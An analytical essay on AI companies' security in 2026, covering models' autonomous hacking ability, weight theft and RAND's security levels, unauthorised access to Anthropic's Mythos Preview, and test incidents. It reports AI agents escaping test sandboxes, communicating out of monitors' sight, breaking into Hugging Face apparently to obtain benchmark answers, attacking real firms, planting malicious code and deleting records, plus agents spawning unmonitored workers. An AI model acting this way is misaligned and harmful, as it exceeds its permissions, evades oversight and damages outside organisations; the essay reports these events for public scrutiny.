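# Dangerous AI capability held by one company, and why its security failures are a public matter

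## What the dangerous capability is and who holds it

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and since the spring of 2026 some of those systems have been able to carry out an attack on a weakly defended computer network from start to finish on their own. Each company decides for itself how well to guard its systems. If its security fails, much of the loss falls on outsiders who never dealt with the company, such as a hospital that loses its records to an intruder or the customers of a bank whose software had an unnoticed flaw. Economists call this harm to outsiders an external cost, and it is the simplest argument for treating these companies' security as a public matter.

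On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and for an account of their defences. He wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never before depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. According to Alper's Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna warned that a hostile non-state group could use a stolen model to endanger all of humanity, and that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click. Many people outside the United States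 may not care about preserving that lead, but the harm a stolen model could do reaches anyone who depends on software.

Few thefts of model weights have come to light, as Alper notes, so Khanna's argument rests on what such a theft could do. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly reported a different practice, in which Chinese companies train their own models on the answers of American ones.

Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, had put similar questions to nine companies in April. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and two young laboratories, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, among the recipients. The senators asked how each firm vets staff with privileged access, and how many of its employees with access to the weights are Chinese nationals. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), they also asked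 whether the companies could prevent a Chinese theft at all, and whether they had a policy of telling the US government when they detect a threat. Both sets of letters requested information but set no standard that the companies had to meet.

### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer. The model's holder is the organisation that has the weights and decides who may use them.

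Most holders of frontier models sell hosted access. Customers send requests to servers that the holder controls and get answers back, but the weights stay on those servers. This lets the holder apply safeguards, measures that make the model refuse or block harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, explains why safeguards depend so much on who has the weights. Monitoring, automated filters and user bans work only while the developer controls access. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline, remains in the weights, but someone who has them can often reverse it easily. AISI was writing about open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, run and modify. The same limits apply to a stolen copy, which the thief has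 no reason to announce.

So a model that is tolerably safe as a product can be dangerous if someone steals its weights. Companies also use new models for their own work, often before or without a public release, and the weights of those models are just as worth stealing.

If a security lapse is any failure by a holder to keep weights, access, discoveries or running models within the limits it set, then theft is only one kind. Discoveries are included because models now find zero-days, which are software flaws that have no patch because the people who could fix them don't know about them. Code that uses a flaw is called an exploit. A company whose model finds thousands of zero-days holds secrets about other people's software, and outsiders who never agreed to it also depend on the company to keep those secrets secure.

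### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the access programme, gives examples of the flaws the model found. One is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security that is often used for firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found several flaws and chained them together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. Anthropic says the model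 did nearly all of this without human steering. The maintainers had patched these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known, and promised the details once a fix was in place.

Anthropic chose who would get the model. Eleven organisations joined as launch partners. They were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and maintainers of open-source software could apply through an Anthropic scheme. The partners were to use the model for defensive work, mainly to find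 and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Partners would share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days. Anthropic calls this arrangement a "gated research preview" on its *Claude Project Glasswing* page.

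The choice of partners makes sense, since a fix at Microsoft or in the Linux kernel protects a huge number of people. It also meant that a private company decided which banks, security vendors and operating system makers would learn of their weaknesses first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners.

Public bodies played a much smaller part. Anthropic wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, and offered to help governments assess the risks. It named no agency that had approved the decision to withhold the model or the list of partners. In Britain, AISI received early access, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood describes its task narrowly, as establishing whether the model really was a step change and where the risk lay. On the public account, then, Anthropic kept the choice of who could use the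 model. It seems to have thought this arrangement provisional, since it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the right place for such work in the medium term.

Six months later, Anthropic widened access but kept control of it. On 6 October it opened an expanded verification programme with three tiers of access, to which security professionals apply, and moved the existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier.

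### From one holder to many

AISI's tests are better evidence than Anthropic's claims about its own model, which would be weak evidence alone because a company gains attention by calling its product too powerful to sell. The institute built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

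The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had told the model to attack and given it initial access. The result shows that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether it could beat a well-defended one. The model also failed at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, although it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial machinery.

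Anthropic was probably the only company with a model this capable for a matter of weeks, perhaps a couple of months. Partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when it was announced on 7 April. The period ended no later than 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and presumably earlier, since OpenAI must have had the model before releasing it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A harder test, Cooling Tower, extends the period somewhat. No model had completed it until a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts by May. That version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, though ten attempts are too few to rank two models with any confidence.

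Sceptics also argued that if GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch brought no catastrophe, then Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In response, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiled the public evidence on the model's cyber abilities. The sceptics' argument has some force against predictions of immediate disaster but less on security, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 as a hosted model, on terms that it controlled. The lack of a catastrophe under those conditions is little evidence of what would happen if somebody ran the same weights with the safeguards removed.

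A few companies held the capability from late April until the middle of the summer. In a July assessment, updated in August, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), working with AISI, counted four publicly released closed-weight models that had finished The Last Ones. The best two finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. By then a very large number of people could send requests to such a model, but still very few organisations had the weights and could therefore lose them.

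Open-weight models extend the capability from a few holders to many, and the leading ones in 2026 were Chinese. In July AISI compared two of them with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (called Z.ai outside China), did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and about as well on simulated networks as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, using its own tests, also found in June that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The open models were also cheaper, with a full-length attempt at a simulated network costing roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

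Capability was growing fast enough that a lag of a few months still meant a sizable gap. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months is roughly one to one and a half doublings. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later came in above that trend. AISI also warned that its July figure could not be used to predict whether open models would reproduce the big jump of April.

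Within weeks, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, which led CAISI to write that solving it was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models". Kimi K3 still completed only 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also did worse on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome on that test is running code of the model's own choosing, which the strongest models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 never did. Moonshot later released the model's weights, TechInformed reported, so outsiders could run it on their own machines.

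GLM-5.3 came closer to matching Mythos Preview. When Zhipu announced it on 14 August, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then tested the published model against its own. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on ExploitBench GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56 in 410, a negligible difference. Less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced as too dangerous for general release, a model with about the same score on one test was available to download.

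Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that Project Glasswing had let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before models of similar ability reached malicious actors, and that "those models have now arrived". It also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and uses such findings to argue for restricted access and an American lead.

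Outside evidence supports the general picture, though less dramatically. Irregular, a company that tests models for offensive cyber skills, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multistage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once each, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, as reported in Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Barry, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a broader index of cyber tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That gap is wider than the ExploitBench figures suggest, but it is probably the fairer estimate, since a model may happen to do unusually well on a single benchmark.

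By the end of August 2026, a capability similar to April's was widely available, and nobody could withdraw it. Again, only a few companies had the stronger models that followed. Each level of capability stays with one or a few companies for some months and then spreads, by which time those companies have the next level.

A company may have a dangerous capability well before anyone outside knows. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had a model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes it as apparently more powerful than the company's best Mythos model. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and said that its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, for work in which the model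 acts on its own, and for generating data. The company told Axios that having such a model was routine, since it trains and tests many exploratory versions that it never intends to release. If so, counting only released models will regularly understate what a thief could find inside a frontier company. Anthropic also had less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in those of earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

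## Theft of a model and how well companies guard against it

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost far less, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

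The thief also escapes the safeguards of hosted access. The loss of monitoring is probably the worst part, because the developer never sees the requests made to a stolen copy. An attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

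Nobody can recall the copies, either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both were far weaker than the models of 2026.

A thief still needs things that the file doesn't contain. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so running them requires a cluster of specialised chips and engineers who know how to spread a model across it. The thief also has to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, although RAND thought an attacker might infer this from the weights. These requirements would stop most amateurs from running a stolen model but would hardly hinder a state or a large company. A thief without the hardware could also sell the weights or publish them for others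 to run.

The theft of a frontier model matters even though open-weight models follow the frontier within months. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have gained less than five months over someone who waited for GLM-5.3. During those months, however, the Project Glasswing partners were finding and patching flaws, so the thief could have attacked a great deal of software before the fixes existed. A thief may also take a model that the company has not released, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which outside defenders have had no chance to prepare for. OpenAI accepts in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that models in internal use may need more security than released ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as unusual among such policies.

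Rivals can get part of a model's ability without its weights if they train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that this gets round the defences American companies have built against weight theft. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains about 10,000 transcripts or more and the copy improves on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology. As one defence, it has a smaller model paraphrase the text Claude produces between steps of a task, because that text is especially useful for training an imitator. When Anthropic tested its defences by training models on transcripts, the gains in coding and cyber-offence fell clearly, but the results in biology were mixed. The company expects that closing off distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive.

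### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study is also the origin of the scale that people now use to rate AI companies' security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and compiled 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

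- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- reaching data or networks by unusual means, such as eavesdropping
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting or pressuring people

Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 attack methods in the real world. Strong defenses against one category of attack don't protect against the others, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its model's weights through a bribed employee.

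RAND then divided attackers into five classes according to the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined each security level by the class it should withstand. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces these definitions. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
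|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor login and access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; monitoring of copies; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Fewer people with access; software that lets staff use weights without copying them; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of defence |
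| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; audited hardware; no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Protection against methods that the defender may not know exist |

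The limit on outgoing data at SL4 slows theft because the weights are so large. At one megabyte per second, copying out a terabyte takes more than eleven days, and at a hundredth of that speed it takes over three years. The company can't disconnect the machines, because customers need the model to be online. But the text that a model sends to a customer is tiny compared with the weights, so the company can keep the limit low and still sell its service.

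The scale first covers insider threats at SL3. RAND warned that a company at SL2 has no systematic protection against its own employees, although they are one of the biggest risks it faces.

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for state theft. The definition of SL4 refers to "standard" operations, and RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of that size a year. A company below SL4 is therefore exposed to fairly routine espionage as well as to rare, very expensive operations. Even SL5 means only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the expensive ones.

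The upper levels of the scale are also the least certain, because the experts largely agreed about what the three weaker classes of attacker could do but disagreed much more about the two strongest. RAND described its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a rating of SL3 is the assessor's judgement, and two competent assessors could reasonably disagree.

### Know-how is harder to guard than a file

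A spy might prefer a company's methods to its finished model. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it more efficiently. The team drew on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts. It listed 44 attack vectors under the same nine headings and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker.

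Stolen weights give the thief one model, which becomes outdated, while a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. According to figures RAND cites, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a thief needs enough chips, data and engineers to use such a method, so it is worth much less than weights to a criminal group and possibly more to a rival laboratory.

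A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is in code, documents, chat messages and its employees' heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are so short that no limit on outgoing data can stop them from leaking. The experts at the workshop said that the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Six of the 44 vectors are new, mostly because people can communicate ideas. The experts were most worried about vectors that involve people, including employees who accidentally give something away.

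The team's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At ISL2, staff informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. At ISL3, the company has formal compartments, each with its own list of authorised people. At ISL4, it separates the compartments cryptographically, and at ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

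For the public, the case for guarding know-how is less clear than the case for guarding weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should keep secret, and they note that people disagree about whether the spread of general improvements does more good than harm. A method that makes models cheaper to run also helps hospitals and small firms. The danger is clearer when a technique lets a small team draw dangerous abilities out of a model anyone can download.

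### Where the companies stand

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed controls against the theft of model weights among the protections the company calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which covered its most capable model at the time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says these protections are aimed at cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together new zero-days. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently met the higher standard of protecting against insiders and states of this kind.

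Anthropic named ten controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, and bandwidth limits slow any attempt to copy them out. Only software on an approved list can run. Staff need physical security keys and authorised devices, and anyone with a privileged cloud account must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic also restricts where it stores data in the cloud, divides its network into segments, monitors it centrally for unusual activity, and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. These are serious measures, and several resemble items on RAND's lists for SL3 and SL4. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the protection is.

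Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this. The blogger thezvi (2026), who had been sceptical of such reports, concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a good deal it did not have to, some of it alarming. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so Anthropic's admission about itself is believable. Its claim about every other developer is weaker evidence, because Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' defences and looks better if they are no stronger than its own.

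The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to its account in Daily Sabah, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. That account does not say who carried out the assessments or when. Two days before the report, the US National Security Agency had warned about AI companies' undisclosed discoveries in cryptography, so how well the two companies keep secrets was already in the news.

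Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as The Free Press Journal (2026) quotes her. She considered that well below what a company needs to protect itself against a state such as China.

ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) paraphrases both companies' replies to the newspaper. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security on which industry and government must cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputes the rating in that paraphrase.

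The rating is plausible, at least for Anthropic, because it fits what the company had already published. RAND's SL3 requires protection against crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. Anthropic claims to protect against the first two but excludes sophisticated insiders, which would put it at SL3 or slightly below, depending on how strictly an assessor applies the insider requirement. There is less evidence for OpenAI's rating. An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also put most AI laboratories at SL2 to SL3, but without more detail it is only weak additional evidence.

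Both companies have been trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that they were recruiting from American intelligence agencies, and that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. Such recruits know how state spies work, which RAND's experts thought many security professionals did not. But hiring them does not change how their data centres are built, and Anthropic expects its task to get harder, because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and thinks AI models are improving faster than defences.

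### Why higher levels slow research

Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers, and restrict what employees can access. Each change interferes with ordinary AI research.

Researchers constantly download open-source code, move data between machines and try things out on whatever computers are free. On an isolated network, bringing in a software library requires a procedure that ends in a review. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also ban AI coding assistants that don't run locally, which would be a real loss to a company whose staff use AI for much of their coding.

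Restrictions on staff may be an even greater burden. A good idea in AI often comes from someone who knows two parts of the work, and strict compartments prevent people from knowing both. The RAND team's ISL4 measures include limits on foreign travel, approved locations for remote work, and reviews of what employees publish or post. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected research, requires staff to have a security clearance or something equivalent, and includes living quarters on site. Many researchers would presumably rather work somewhere without these rules.

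Security controls on suppliers slow a company's purchases of computing power while its competitors install chips as fast as they can get them. A company at RAND's SL4 has to audit the code inside its hardware, and at ISL5 it uses a separate purchasing channel for each compartment so that one compromised supplier can't expose everything.

The experts with an intelligence background mostly thought measures such as shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. On the broader loss of productivity, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that both sides accepted that strong security was very expensive and that the threat was real.

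The trade-off between security and fast research is a much better excuse for being below SL4 than for being below SL3. The RAND team thought that SL1 and SL2 impose little burden and that a company could probably reach SL3 while keeping a recognisable corporate structure. If the December ratings are right, the two companies have not quite finished the security work that is compatible with fast research.

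Even above SL3, a company has some choice about which work its security measures slow down. It could protect its weights at SL4 and its know-how only at ISL2, a combination that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give as a reasonable example. Guarding a file on a few servers disrupts daily work much less than guarding everything researchers say and write, and the weights are what a thief needs to run a dangerous model straight away. The company would still be open to industrial espionage, but it would bear most of the loss itself, so this looks like the best trade-off available for outsiders.

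A company has to decide whether to pursue SL5 before it has a model that plainly needs it. Reaching that level could take five years of research and development, according to the forum post, and RAND expects secure buildings and vetted staff to take years as well, possibly with government help. If cyber capability keeps growing at its recent rate, a company that starts when the danger is obvious will have several generations of dangerous models before the work is finished.

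### How much the lack of known thefts proves

There is very little public evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier company's weights. The leaks that RAND counted became known because the models appeared online. According to Anthropic, the contractors who gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model but did not reach its weights.

This silence is decent evidence that no criminal gang or activist has taken the weights of a leading model, because they would probably have sold or published them, and someone would have noticed. It is weaker evidence against theft by an intelligence service, which has good reason to keep quiet, since the developer would tighten its defences on learning of the theft.

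The lack of public reports should give little reassurance about theft by states, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and that one in five such thefts becomes public within a year. After a year without news, your estimate should fall only to about 17 per cent. If nine in ten thefts became public within a year, it should fall to just over 2 per cent.

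The first assumption is probably closer to the truth. RAND noted that most advanced intruders, such as state hackers, stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security interviewees said the public never learned of the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about. Attackers have also broken into organisations with far more experience of espionage than an AI company, including several US intelligence agencies. More recently, Chinese operations breached Microsoft and the US State Department, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority*.

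A company may also fail to notice a theft. In one incident from Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, and it had no monitoring record to confirm its view that the deletion was a mistake. A theft might not be noticed this way, because copying a model's files doesn't delete anything.

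## Unauthorised users and tests that reached real systems

A company can lose control of a dangerous model even while the weights stay on its servers. People without permission may gain access to the model, or the model may act on outside systems during a test. Both happened several times in 2026, so there is much better evidence on these lapses than on stolen weights.

### Use by people without permission

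The first lapse involving Claude Mythos Preview exposed information about the model but gave nobody access to it. In March 2026, before announcing the model, Anthropic left unpublished documents about it in a database that anyone could open. Fortune learned of the model's existence that way, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). Leaving the documents exposed was an elementary mistake for a company that was about to withhold the model from general release.

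Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group of unauthorised users had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group shared a private chat channel for gathering information on unreleased AI models, and showed Bloomberg its access through screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a chain of breached suppliers behind the episode. Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect beyond a vendor's systems.

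The company's Risk Report of 14 August, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, gives a fuller account. In April an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which supply the human ratings used in training, had exploited a flaw and were using models outside their assigned work. The flaw had existed for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks contractors could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data, or got into the company's core networks.

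These two accounts probably describe the same event. Both involve contractors in April, and the two weeks match the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. But the details differ somewhat: the group in Bloomberg's report worked out where to find the model, while the contractors in Anthropic's account obtained a key. If these were separate events, Anthropic lost control of access to its most restricted model twice in a month.

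The 90 minutes show that Anthropic responded quickly once it knew about the access. The two weeks matter more to outsiders, because a hostile user could have attacked many systems in that time, and Anthropic found out only because someone told it. The group said it was only curious, and it reportedly carried out no cyberattacks. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He was guessing about China, but a spy, unlike this group, would have kept the access secret.

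### Eleven months without biological filters

The same contractor platforms had a bigger and older problem. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. None of them had to bypass the filters, as someone did in the case that led to the June order against Claude Fable 5.

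Anthropic also could not review past warnings, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off their logging. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable class of weapon-maker that Anthropic plans for. The company wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance in red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output.

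Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The Next Web reports that the company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk.

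That is probably right, but the check was weakest on the red-teaming transcripts, where Anthropic thought an infiltrator could have hidden. Staff read only 30 of the 378. If ten had been harmful, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 43 per cent chance of missing all ten. A small team could have read the other 348 in a few days.

Anthropic also corrected its February Risk Report, which had overlooked the platforms. It raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, and it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it did before.

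### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Companies test a model's hacking ability by giving it a practice target and telling it to break in. They usually turn off the commercial product's safeguards to see what the model can do without them. With those safeguards off, only the isolation of the test environment protects everyone else.

In July 2026 that isolation failed at OpenAI. The company was testing agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software flaws. The agents escaped through a zero-day and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They think the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions, which would have been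 easier than solving the exercises. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, besides breaching Hugging Face, the agents got into the systems of a Modal Labs customer and an account on another, unnamed service.

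OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled a further detection on 5 July did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. The security team fixed the weaknesses it had found, and the tests resumed.

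Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this is how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

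### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In three cases, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had noticed.

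Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public library of Python software, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials found there to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

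Anthropic found all three cases by 24 July, notified the victims on the 27th, and published its report on the 30th. The two organisations it could reach had not detected anything.

Anthropic's first account was too favourable. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to read 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe. The September report also said that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July report had not mentioned.

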